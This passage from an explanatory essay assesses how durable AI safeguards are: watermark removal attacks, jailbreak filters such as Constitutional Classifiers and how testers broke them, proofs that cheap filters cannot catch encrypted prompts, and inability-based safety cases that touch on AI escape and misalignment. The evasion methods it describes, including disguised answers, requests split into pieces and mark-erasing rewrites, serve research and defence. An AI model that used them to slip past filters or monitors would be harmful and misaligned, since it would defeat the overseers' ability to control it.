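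By this estimate, an attacker who has the key must change about a quarter of the tokens, and one who doesn't must change about half. That is a real obstacle for someone who swaps words by hand, but much less of one for someone who has a model rewrite every sentence, since most of the words change anyway.

An attacker can also try to work out the lists by submitting a lot of text to the detector. With a vocabulary of 50,000, this would take 2.5 billion tokens if each list depends on one previous token, and 125 trillion if it depends on two. But a longer window of previous tokens makes the watermark more fragile, because changing one word changes the lists for several words after it. The researchers recommend a window of two or three tokens for the basic method, and suggest that a company could also switch between several keys.

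The key doesn't necessarily hide that a model has a watermark. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an audit of a deployed language model, describes a test that varies the words before an uncertain choice and checks whether some of them consistently push the model away from a particular option. The test can give a false positive, since a model without a watermark may also have such a preference.

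Kirchenbauer and colleagues assumed that attackers would only have models much weaker than the marked one. In their own test, a small model, T5-Large, replaced words in 500 marked texts. Replacing up to 10% of the words barely affected detection. Replacing 30% weakened detection more, but it tripled the text's perplexity, a measure of how unnatural it looks to a language model. A better model wouldn't have to make the text so unnatural to remove the watermark. The text watermark is therefore a weakness-based safeguard even when it has a key, because it depends on attackers' models being bad at rewriting.

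An attacker can also use the marked model itself, for example by asking it to put an emoji after every word and then deleting the emojis. Each green list depended on a deleted emoji, so the green count falls to chance level. The researchers considered tricks of this type the strongest attacks they knew of. They noted that the model must be able to follow such an odd instruction without writing worse, which is easier for more capable models. They suggested training models to refuse such requests.

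### Marks in pictures

A company can mark a picture after it is finished or while the model generates it. Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024) explain in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* that a mark added afterwards works on any picture, including a photograph, but anyone with the original can compare the two versions and see what changed. SynthID adds its mark afterwards, and *SynthID-Image* warns that attackers have a much easier time if they have both versions.

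When a mark is built in during generation, there is no unmarked original to compare the picture with. A diffusion model starts from random numbers and gradually turns them into a picture, so the company can hide a pattern in those starting numbers. The Tree-Ring watermark, for instance, uses a pattern of concentric rings. But a neural network can easily learn this pattern, and Gunn and colleagues used one to remove the mark with little effect on the picture.

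Their own watermark uses a pseudorandom code (PRC), an idea introduced in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024). The version of Stable Diffusion they use starts each picture from 16,384 random numbers, about half of them negative. The PRC watermark sets which numbers are negative and leaves their sizes random. The key contains a secret list of small groups of positions, three to a group in most of the experiments. It also specifies whether each group should have an even or odd number of minus signs, and nearly all the groups in a marked picture match. The detector runs the generation process backwards to estimate the starting numbers, then checks the groups. To someone without the key, the signs look random, and there are about 730 billion possible groups of three to check.

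According to the researchers' proof of undetectability, no efficient program without the key can tell marked pictures from unmarked ones, even after requesting many of them. The mark therefore can't reduce picture quality in any way that such a program could measure, and attackers can't train a network to recognize the mark and then use that network to make forgeries. When the researchers trained one on 15,000 pictures, half of them marked, it did no better than guessing on new pictures. The same network learned to recognize every other watermark they tested.

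The proof is about an idealized version with large enough settings, and it says nothing about whether the mark survives editing. That depends on how many of the signs the detector recovers correctly. If each sign has flipped with probability p, a group of t signs still follows its rule with probability

(1 + (1 − 2p)ᵗ) / 2.

An unmarked picture scores about 50%, and with roughly 16,000 groups the score rarely strays more than 1 percentage point from that. (The table leaves out a little noise that the scheme adds itself, and the real detector gives more weight to signs it is surer of.)

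| Signs flipped | Groups of three that follow the rule | Groups of seven that follow the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 60.5% |
| 20% | 60.8% | 51.4% |
| 30% | 53.2% | 50.1% |
| 40% | 50.4% | 50.0% |

With groups of three, the mark is easy to detect when 30% of the signs have flipped and nearly undetectable at 40%. The attacker doesn't need to know which signs matter, because flipping enough of them at random works too. A longer key would make the groups harder to guess but wouldn't keep the signs from flipping. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) describes the same limit for the hidden message a PRC can carry. The decoder recovers the message correctly as long as the number of flipped bits stays below a fixed level.

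Larger groups hide the mark better but make it more fragile. Gunn and colleagues say groups of seven would be better for cryptographic secrecy, but they mostly used groups of three because the mark then survives more editing. They estimate that brute force could find a group of three in about 270 million steps, which is well within reach of an ordinary computer. *Confidential Error-Correcting Codes* (2026) reports a similar problem with another kind of PRC, which is harder to detect but tolerates too few errors to be practical.

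Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, then found faster attacks on the secrecy itself. One attack can detect a mark in about 4 million operations. Against another, the picture version provides less than 46 bits of security, while cryptographers usually aim for 128. Better settings and a safer way of generating keys would help. But to reach 128 bits, the text version would need outputs of more than 16 million tokens, about 500 times the longest output the researchers give for current models. These attacks came from mathematical analysis and didn't depend on better image or language models.

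The PRC watermark did well in its makers' removal tests. They tried ten kinds of attack, including regeneration with Stable Diffusion 2.1, and none got the detection rate below 99% without noticeably harming the pictures. Yet in Pleimling and colleagues' later tests, SDXL erased every PRC mark. SDXL dates from 2023, so a model that could remove the mark was already available when the watermark came out. (The two teams measured picture quality differently, so their results don't strictly contradict each other.)

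### A proof that determined attackers can win

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved that under certain assumptions no watermark can resist every efficient attacker, whatever key it uses. They call a watermark strong if such an attacker can't erase it without making the output significantly worse. Their proof that strong watermarks are impossible has two assumptions:

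- The attacker can judge whether a changed output answers the original prompt at least as well as before.
- The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and enough of these changes can lead from one good output to practically any other.

The attacker starts with the marked output and makes a small change, such as replacing a few words. If the result is at least as good, the attacker keeps it and changes it again. If not, the attacker discards it and tries another change. This is a random walk among good outputs, and after enough steps the output no longer depends on the one the attacker started with.

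A usable watermark's detector must rarely flag text or pictures the model didn't make, so the watermark can mark only a small fraction of all good outputs. The attacker's walk will therefore almost certainly end on an unmarked one. If the detector wrongly flags one unmarked output in 1,000, it will flag the attacker's final version about that often too. The attacker doesn't need the key, or even need to know which watermark the company used.

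The designer can't stop the attacker from removing the mark by marking most of the good outputs, because the detector would then flag good answers that people had written themselves. Some prompts have only one good answer, such as the solution to a set of equations in a required format. The attacker can't change such an answer without making it worse, but the designer can't hide a mark in it either.

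The second assumption is easier to doubt. Some good outputs might be impossible to reach by small changes, or the walk might take too long to be practical. The attacker also ends up with a different output, though an equally good one. That is fine for a student, who only needs an essay that would get the same grade. Someone who has faked a photograph of a particular politician in a certain room has to keep the face and the room, which rules out many changes. But they can still vary the lighting, textures and small details, so plenty of other pictures would serve the purpose.

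Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on text from the language model Llama 2. A small model proposed changes, and GPT-3.5 or a similar judge decided which to keep. The average z fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green-list watermark, and from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7 for two other text watermarks. GPT-4 preferred the original texts to the altered ones, but by less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. The attack came out ten months after the green-list watermark, so that watermark lasted at most ten months.

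Better models make both assumptions easier to meet. A model that can write a good essay can usually recognize one, and in 2023 the researchers expected that models would eventually be able to judge images and audio too. Better models also propose changes that are more likely to preserve quality, which shortens the search.

The researchers also describe a thought experiment in which a user adds an arbitrary mathematical condition to a prompt, chosen so that only one of the many good answers is likely to meet it. If the model is capable enough to find that answer, it has no alternatives to choose between, and so no way to embed a watermark through its choice. Models in 2023 couldn't check even simple conditions of this kind, but the example shows why a more capable model may be harder to watermark.

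### Removal tests since 2024

"Erasing the Invisible", a contest at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, invited teams to remove watermarks from pictures without spoiling the pictures. According to *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025), the contest had two tracks, each with 300 marked pictures. Teams knew the watermarking method but not its secret settings in one track, and knew nothing about the method in the other. The organizers measured how many marks their detector still found when set to flag only 0.1% of unmarked pictures.

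*Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) describes a contest entry that came fifth out of 65. The entry removed the watermark from all 150 of its test pictures with little loss of quality. Attackers in the contest could submit results up to five times a day and see their scores, an advantage a real attacker would have only if a company let strangers use its detector.

Removing a mark may not require a powerful model. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) tested whether adding a second watermark removes the first, using eight attacking methods against six watermarks. Applying the same method a second time removed marks that had been added to finished pictures, and a method called ZoDiac removed marks made during generation. Whoever marks a picture last can also plausibly claim to have made it. The key still prevents the attacker from forging the original mark, but that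 doesn't help the original owner much if the detector can no longer find it.

*MarkNull* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that reduced the average accuracy of the hidden messages in nine image watermarks to 53%, where guessing would give 50%. It also reports a 100% success rate against SynthID, which fits the warning in *SynthID-Image* that attackers could use powerful generative models to rebuild a picture without its mark.

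### What a removable mark is still good for

The defenders' best reply is that most people never try to remove a watermark. Someone who makes a birthday card with an image generator has no reason to. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that weak watermarks, which resist only certain kinds of changes, "will not foil a determined attacker" but can still keep AI output out of training data and make cheating or misinformation less convenient.

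Careless attackers may fail too. Suppose a student has a marked essay of 1,000 words, half of them green, with γ at 0.25. If the student thoroughly rewrites 700 words and leaves 300 alone, the essay still has about 325 green words and z is 5.5. To escape detection, the student would have to rewrite more of the essay or use a tool that does.

How reliably a detector shows whether a picture is AI-generated depends on whether it finds a watermark. The table is based on four assumptions: half the pictures on a website are AI-generated, all of those had a watermark at first, the detector flags 0.1% of the real pictures, and nobody forges watermarks.

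| AI pictures whose marks survive | Chance that a flagged picture is AI-generated | Chance that an unflagged picture is AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 99.9% | 2% |
| 50% | 99.8% | 33% |
| 20% | 99.5% | 44% |

As long as the key prevents forgery, finding a watermark remains strong evidence that content is AI-generated, even if most marks have disappeared. As removal gets easier, failing to find one becomes much weaker evidence that the content is not AI-generated. The overall survival rate can also be misleading, because people who want to deceive others have the most reason to remove a mark. A website might detect 98% of its AI pictures and still miss most of the harmful fakes.

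A company can make attacks harder by limiting who can use the detector. Gunn and colleagues suggest giving the key only to large distributors of information, such as Meta and X, which could filter out AI-generated disinformation. Most attackers would then lack the feedback that the contest teams had, but a journalist or voter checking a picture would have to rely on those companies.

### What the marking laws require

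Governments have made marking compulsory despite these weaknesses. Dent (2026) reported in *EU announces new rules on AI transparency* on 3 August 2026 that the European Union's rules had become enforceable. Companies that offer generative AI there must mark its output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form. Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply, according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

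The rules already affect people outside Europe. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* that Anthropic signed the EU's code on marking and applied it everywhere. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that some people objected that marking would make AI writing worse, but experts rejected this claim.

California's first requirements also took effect at the start of August. According to Maxwell's *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* (2026), AI-generated pictures and sound must carry embedded data that people can verify and track. On 30 September the state widened the law with immediate effect. The law had covered only systems with more than a million monthly users, but it now covers any generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California, according to Morrison Foerster's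 *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

The EU's AI Act requires marks to be robust only as far as is technically feasible given the state of the art, so companies don't have to guarantee that a mark will work forever. California has amended its 2024 law twice in two years, so its lawmakers can also respond to new attacks.

A company can still use its old key to find a watermark after better models come out, if nobody has altered the picture. The mark is at risk when someone runs the picture through a newer model, whether to remove the mark or to sharpen the image. If that model belongs to a company that follows the marking rules, the new image may carry its own mark, but someone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave the new image unmarked.

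## Do filters last longer because their owners can update them?

A company that finds a weakness in its filter can fix it for every user at once. Breaking the filter later also doesn't reveal the answers it blocked earlier, because the model never wrote them. A forger, by contrast, may keep a copy of a Glaze-protected painting and remove the protection later. Updates have made the best filters for language models much harder to break, but experts keep finding ways past them. The company also can't take back a dangerous answer that somebody obtained before the update.

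### How a filter screens a conversation

AI companies train their chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, such as questions about making chemical weapons. Users can often get around this training with a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets the chatbot to answer anyway. Companies therefore add classifiers, separate AI models that check what goes into the chatbot and what comes out.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's version. An input classifier checks each request before the chatbot answers it. An output classifier estimates, after every token the chatbot writes, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a set threshold.

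To train the classifiers, the researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted subjects, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote example requests and answers for these subjects. Other programs translated the examples, reworded them and disguised them with known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers would learn to recognize the same content in many forms. If a new danger appears, the company can add it to the list and generate new examples.

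Lowering a filter's threshold catches more harmful answers but also blocks more harmless ones, which limits how strict a company can make the filter. One version of Anthropic's classifiers raised the share of refused requests by 0.38 percentage points. At a service that handles 10 million requests a day, that would mean 38,000 more refusals, most of them presumably for people who had done nothing wrong.

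### What it means to call a filter robust

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) explains that in computer security, a defense counts as robust if the strongest attackers can't reliably get past it, even with plenty of computing power and full knowledge of how it works. Developers of defenses for language models have often settled for a much lower standard, such as blocking a fixed list of old attacks.

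Researchers had already made this mistake with image classifiers. Many defenses against adversarial examples did well in their developers' tests, then failed when somebody adapted an attack to them. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Nasr and colleagues report that others, including Athalye and colleagues in 2018 and Tramèr and colleagues in 2020, later broke defenses from leading conferences with variants of simple, well-known attacks. One approach, computing fresh attacks against the model throughout its training, did bring meaningful robustness, but only against the kinds of attack used in the training.

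Anthropic's claims are about universal jailbreaks, which get detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues focus on these because a novice trying to make a weapon would need correct answers to a long series of questions and couldn't tell when an answer was wrong. A filter can therefore let some harmful answers through and still prevent universal jailbreaks.

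### Twelve defenses against determined attackers

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve recent defenses for language models, including filters, extra instructions to the model and training on examples of attacks. Most of the defenses' developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The researchers used programs that propose an attack, score how well it works and revise it, and held an online contest with more than 500 participants. The attacks got past most of the defenses more than 90% of the time.

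Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, let through only 2% of the attacks in a standard test, but an attack adapted to it succeeded 96% of the time. The model came out in July 2025 and the attack was published in October, so the protection lasted three months at most.

Four of the twelve defenses were filters. The adapted attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Combining several filters didn't stop the attacks either. Another defense, MELON, relied on keeping a test instruction secret from attackers. The search program beat it 76% of the time when given no details of how it worked and 95% when given full details, so secrecy helped only a little.

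These results are weaker evidence of how long an updated filter lasts. Each defense stayed the same while the attackers worked on it, and the search program had access to the filters' confidence scores, which a company doesn't have to reveal. Three of the filters were based on BERT, a much smaller and older kind of language model than the ones they guarded. The researchers also tested whether anyone could break each defense and deliberately didn't measure how hard it was, which matters a great deal to a company that only has to stay ahead until its next update.

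### Anthropic's classifiers, one year apart

Sharma and colleagues tested how hard their classifiers were to get past by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They invited 405 people, including experienced testers, to try to make a guarded model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The best participant got six answers with about as much detail as an unguarded model gives.

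This prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. A later version was more practical, raising the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the chatbot by 23.7%. In an automated test, the chatbot refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts with this version's classifiers and 14% with none. But the 3,000 hours of human attacks tested only the stricter prototype, so the best evidence that the classifiers were robust didn't apply to the more practical version.

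In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) later had testers attack a practical version of the same design. The testers found 13 serious jailbreaks, defined as ones that got useful answers to more than five of eight target questions. Four of these worked on all eight, and finding one took an average of 27 hours. The design had been public for a year by then, so it lasted at most that long.

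Some testers had broken a harmful request into pieces that looked innocent on their own, and others had made the chatbot disguise its answers. The output classifier couldn't always interpret a disguised answer because it wasn't given the question. These tricks also made the chatbot less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of difficult science questions correctly, but only 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. That is a serious drawback for a novice who can't check the answers. However, the gap between the two attacks suggests that a better one might reduce accuracy less.

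Anthropic's researchers responded with a classifier that reads the question and the answer together. They then reduced the computation the system needs by screening every conversation with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the chatbot computes internally. The probe adds almost no computation because the chatbot has already produced those numbers. It passes about 5.5% of conversations to a larger classifier for a second check.

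| System | Attempts by testers | Serious breaks | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Users' requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

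The redesign clearly saved a lot of computing power. The evidence that it improved robustness is weaker, because testers found so few breaks. They spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious break, which took 30 hours. At the old system's rate, they would have found about 3.7 breaks in the same number of attempts, and about 12% of the time they would have found one or none by chance. Together, the three newer systems had 8 breaks in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate. That is better evidence that the redesign helped, though the researchers changed the questions and the payments partway through.

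No tester in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two systems. But experts outside the program, using automated tools and a lot of effort, found universal jailbreaks for the system that used a small classifier followed by a larger one. When a group of testers finds no universal jailbreak, the filter may just have been too hard to break with the time and tools they had.

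### How long experts need to break a filter

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, compares safeguards from different companies in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It found universal jailbreaks in every system it examined, but experts needed 40 times as long to find one for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, says in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time rose from about 10 minutes to about 7 hours.

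Companies have mostly strengthened their safeguards where they see the greatest danger. On one model, the institute needed about 5 hours to get past the safeguards against biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Differences in capability explained only about 10% of the differences between models in resistance to jailbreaks. Davies attributes the improvement to effort and investment instead.

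In 2026, the institute tested the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from helping with cyberattacks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, its experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had supplied. The earlier seven-hour figure was for biological misuse, so the two results don't show that progress had stalled. OpenAI updated the safeguards afterward, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. Frequent updates make it harder for outsiders to know how good a filter is, because the version they tested may no longer be in use.

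Attackers are also automating their work. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced a program that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Companies can automate their own search for jailbreaks too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that the company spent more than 700,000 hours of GPU time looking for universal ones. It also reports that the cyber safeguards on the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that these safeguards can get in the way of harmless users.

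Later that month, the research organization FAR.AI estimated what it would cost to break four leading models reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 withstood every attack FAR.AI tried. It found no universal jailbreak for either that would cost an attacker less than about $14,000, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 could each be broken for less than $300. An amateur would probably give up long before spending $14,000, but a criminal group might not. Attackers can also choose the model with the weakest safeguards, so a company's update only denies them capabilities that less protected models lack.

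A filter that takes seven hours to break is a real improvement on one that takes ten minutes, but one expert can still break it in a working day. Updates are especially useful if that expert publishes the method, because an update can make the method useless overnight.

### What an update can fix

A dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how quickly a company can update its filters. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company released the model on June 9 with classifiers meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Amazon researchers found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities anyway and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic took the model offline for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality. By June 30, Anthropic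 had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and it restored access the next day.

The fix was ready three weeks after release, and for most of that time nobody could use the bypass because the model was offline. A company can't withdraw a model once it has published the weights. Taking the model offline also cut off legitimate users, and Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. If each new jailbreak makes the filter stricter, the filter may eventually become too annoying to keep.

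How much an update helps depends on how quickly the company learns of a break. Suppose attackers need an average of B days to find a new way past the filter, and the company then needs R days to notice and fix it. If each fix sends the attackers back to the start, somebody can get past the filter for a share of the time equal to

R / (B + R).

If attackers take 60 days to find a break and the owner takes 20 to fix it, the filter is broken 25% of the time. Doubling the time it takes to find a break lowers this to 14%, as does halving the time it takes to fix one. But attackers who can adapt their old method won't need another 60 days, and a break they keep secret may work for much longer than 20.

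Companies pay people to report jailbreaks, and Anthropic also hires firms to look for them on public forums and black markets. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic says government testers found a universal jailbreak that it is using to improve its safeguards.

For some kinds of misuse, the share of time that a filter can be bypassed matters most. Someone who uses a chatbot to write scam messages has to keep getting past the filter, so cutting that share from 25% to 14% prevents a good deal of harm. But someone who wants instructions for a weapon may need to get past it for only a few hours, and later updates won't erase what they saved.

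Some breaks are less serious than others, however. Anthropic argues that the Amazon technique gave attackers nothing new, because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It had set the filter to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a small break would be unlikely to let dangerous ones through. Days after the launch, it had also disputed claims of a jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek.

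Anthropic has published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, and the rating depends partly on what other tools can already do. One example is a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would be serious if no other tool could find the flaw at the time. Today it would get the lowest rating because every security scanner detects the flaw.

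A filter may therefore not need to last long if the harm it prevents fades. For example, once defenders have repaired a vulnerability, it matters much less whether a chatbot will reveal it. Instructions for making a biological weapon, however, stay dangerous, even if a less protected model can also provide them and the filter is no longer useful.

### Why a cheap filter can't catch everything

Updates can't overcome every limit. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that, for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones.

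Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which someone can create quickly but which takes a long series of steps to solve. In the best-known version, the creator multiplies two large prime numbers, p and q, to get n. The solver receives n, a starting number r and a number of steps t, and has to calculate

r^(2ᵗ) mod n.

This means squaring r, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n, and repeating both steps t times. Cryptographers believe nobody can do this substantially faster without knowing p and q, even with many computers working at once. The creator knows p and q, and can first replace the enormous exponent 2ᵗ with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

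For example, if p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, then n is 77. The solver squares ten times and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The creator divides 2¹⁰, or 1,024, by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates 2⁴ = 16 directly. This shortcut saves much more work when the primes are hundreds of digits long and there are billions of steps.

In the proof, the puzzle's solution unlocks an encrypted harmful request. Language models use random numbers to choose their words, so an attacker can use a model to generate an innocent-looking prompt, with the puzzle and the encrypted request in place of those numbers. The guarded model recovers both from the prompt, solves the puzzle and follows the request. A filter that doesn't have time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this prompt from an ordinary one.

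The result holds only if time-lock puzzles exist. A large quantum computer would break the version based on prime numbers, but cryptographers have also built time-lock puzzles from lattice problems that they expect to withstand one. Ball and colleagues also proved that if the model shares a secret key with the attacker, even a filter with more computing time than the model would fail. This second result needs only the weaker assumption that some functions are easy to calculate and hard to reverse.

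Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main proof is contrived, since it has to look for hidden puzzles and follow the instructions it finds. The proof rules out a guarantee that a prompt filter that uses little compute will work on every model. It doesn't show that anyone could attack today's chatbots this way, or how often real filters miss something.

A company can also filter the model's answers, which might catch a harmful one even if the prompt looked innocent. Ball and colleagues proved that output filters can fail too, but only where it is hard to judge whether an answer is harmful. Their example is a complex business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. A detailed weapon recipe should be easier to recognize, unless the model disguises it.

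A filter could also reword every prompt, which might destroy a hidden message. Ball and colleagues proved that this fails if a suitable watermark could survive the same rewording. Known watermarks often don't survive thorough rewriting, so the proof doesn't rule out this approach. The filter would also have to preserve what honest users meant.

As in the proof, the attacks on Anthropic's older classifiers used material that the chatbot could interpret but a smaller classifier couldn't. Anthropic's probe is one way to narrow this gap. Ball and colleagues' conclusion is about filters outside the model, while the probe uses the model's own internal numbers and so may benefit from the model's interpretation of the material. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on one open model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.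 But the probe is a simple formula and may not recognize every harmful request.

An unchanged filter will probably become easier to evade as the model it guards improves. A stronger model should understand requests disguised in more elaborate ways and lose less accuracy when answering them. Owners can respond by rebuilding the filter from a newer model, as Anthropic did when it moved its larger classifier from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Haiku 4.5. They have to keep doing this as the guarded model improves, and each upgrade may make the filter more expensive to run. Ball and colleagues point out that if the filter became as capable as the model, the company could use it in place of the model, but would then need a way to ensure the filter itself was safe.

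## Do safety guarantees that rest on what AI cannot do expire the same way?

A developer needs a filter against questions about weapons only if its model could give useful answers. If the model is weak enough, the developer can instead argue that it is safe because it can't cause the harm, which is called an inability argument. Like a CAPTCHA, an inability argument depends on something AI can't yet do, so it becomes less convincing as models improve. But a developer can test a new model before releasing it and hold it back if the argument no longer applies, which an artist can't do with the models a forger might use.

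### How a failed test becomes a safety claim

Inability arguments are usually part of a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues adapted the method to AI in *Safety Cases* (2024). In their version, a developer might have to show that its systems have less than a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe during a set period.

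Clymer and colleagues explain four arguments that an AI system is safe by asking why a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant (inability), may be in jail (control) or may be someone who doesn't steal (trustworthiness), or the head of a security service may vouch for the diamond's safety (deference). The inability argument expires as the infant grows up, and Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the four arguments in roughly that order as AI becomes more powerful.

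To make an inability argument, a developer first asks a red team, a group that plays the attacker, to list ways the model could cause the harm. Testing these directly would often be dangerous, so the red team designs proxy tasks, which are safer and which a model should be able to do if it could carry out the real plan. One plan on Clymer and colleagues' list is for an AI system to survive on the internet by earning its own money. The proxy task is to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a website for paid piecework. If the model can't do that, the developer concludes that it couldn't carry out the plan.

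This conclusion can be wrong if the model has an ability that testing didn't reveal, so Clymer and colleagues want developers to train the model on demonstrations of the task and test it again. The conclusion can also be wrong if the red team missed an easier plan, or if the model gains the ability during the deployment window, the period that the safety case covers.

The last requirement gives the claim an end date. A test result applies to one model with certain tools, but users may later connect that model to better scaffolding, software that helps it plan and act. Clymer and colleagues therefore want a margin of safety in which the model also fails at easier versions of the dangerous task. Even for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model they consider unlikely to cause a catastrophe, they find it hard to rule out that later scaffolding could make a difference. Extending the deployment window should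 require a new assessment.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, applies the method to hacking. It divides the main claim into narrower ones until a test result can support each of them. Part of this work is specifying the test conditions, which can matter as much as the task. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking into a practice server on each attempt. In a test that allows ten attempts, it will almost certainly not get in. If attempts become cheap enough for an attacker to make a thousand, the chance of getting in at least once rises to 63%, even though the model hasn't changed.

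Clymer and colleagues think inability arguments can provide strong evidence but rate their scalability as weak. A system that could do half of all cognitive work, by economic value, would probably have some dangerous abilities too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise expected early safety cases to rely on inability, but warned that AI systems would "eventually cross dangerous capability thresholds".

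### Which claims have already weakened?

In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues wrote that tests strongly suggested AI systems could not develop biological weapons on their own, support themselves on the internet or escape to an unmonitored server. Developers have since had to give up some claims of this kind.

In biology, the change came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against weapons misuse. Anthropic hadn't established that the model was dangerous, but could no longer rule it out as it had for earlier models. An argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability can therefore fail well before the model has that ability. By October 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was writing of "concerning results in bio uplift trials", which measure how much a model helps people with dangerous biology. He added that the company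 had blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached "nation-state-level hacking ability" by March 2026. They campaign against building superhuman AI, and their phrase isn't a formal threshold. But in April, Anthropic took the ability seriously enough to start Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to the model so they could secure their software.

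The argument about automated research weakened within months. The worry is that AI could take over research and development in some field and speed it up dangerously. In February 2026, Anthropic judged the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or any weaker model causing a catastrophe this way to be very low. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no" (METR, 2026). METR based its agreement on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

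Evidence of that kind comes too late to help anyone decide whether to release a model, and it didn't support the same confidence in the next models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic was running out of ways to show that they hadn't. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's guide for security specialists to the company's report, says that its best task-based tests had saturated. Once models pass nearly every task in a test, the test can't show that they lack the ability.

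METR also reviewed what Anthropic said about misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the safeguards or training being good enough. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

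This fairly light review relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but asked only for small changes that did not affect its conclusions. METR agreed mainly because of the model's limitations, so the review gives little reassurance about stronger models, which may have fewer. Anthropic's own rating of this risk had already risen from "very low" to "low".

### Estimating when an inability argument will expire

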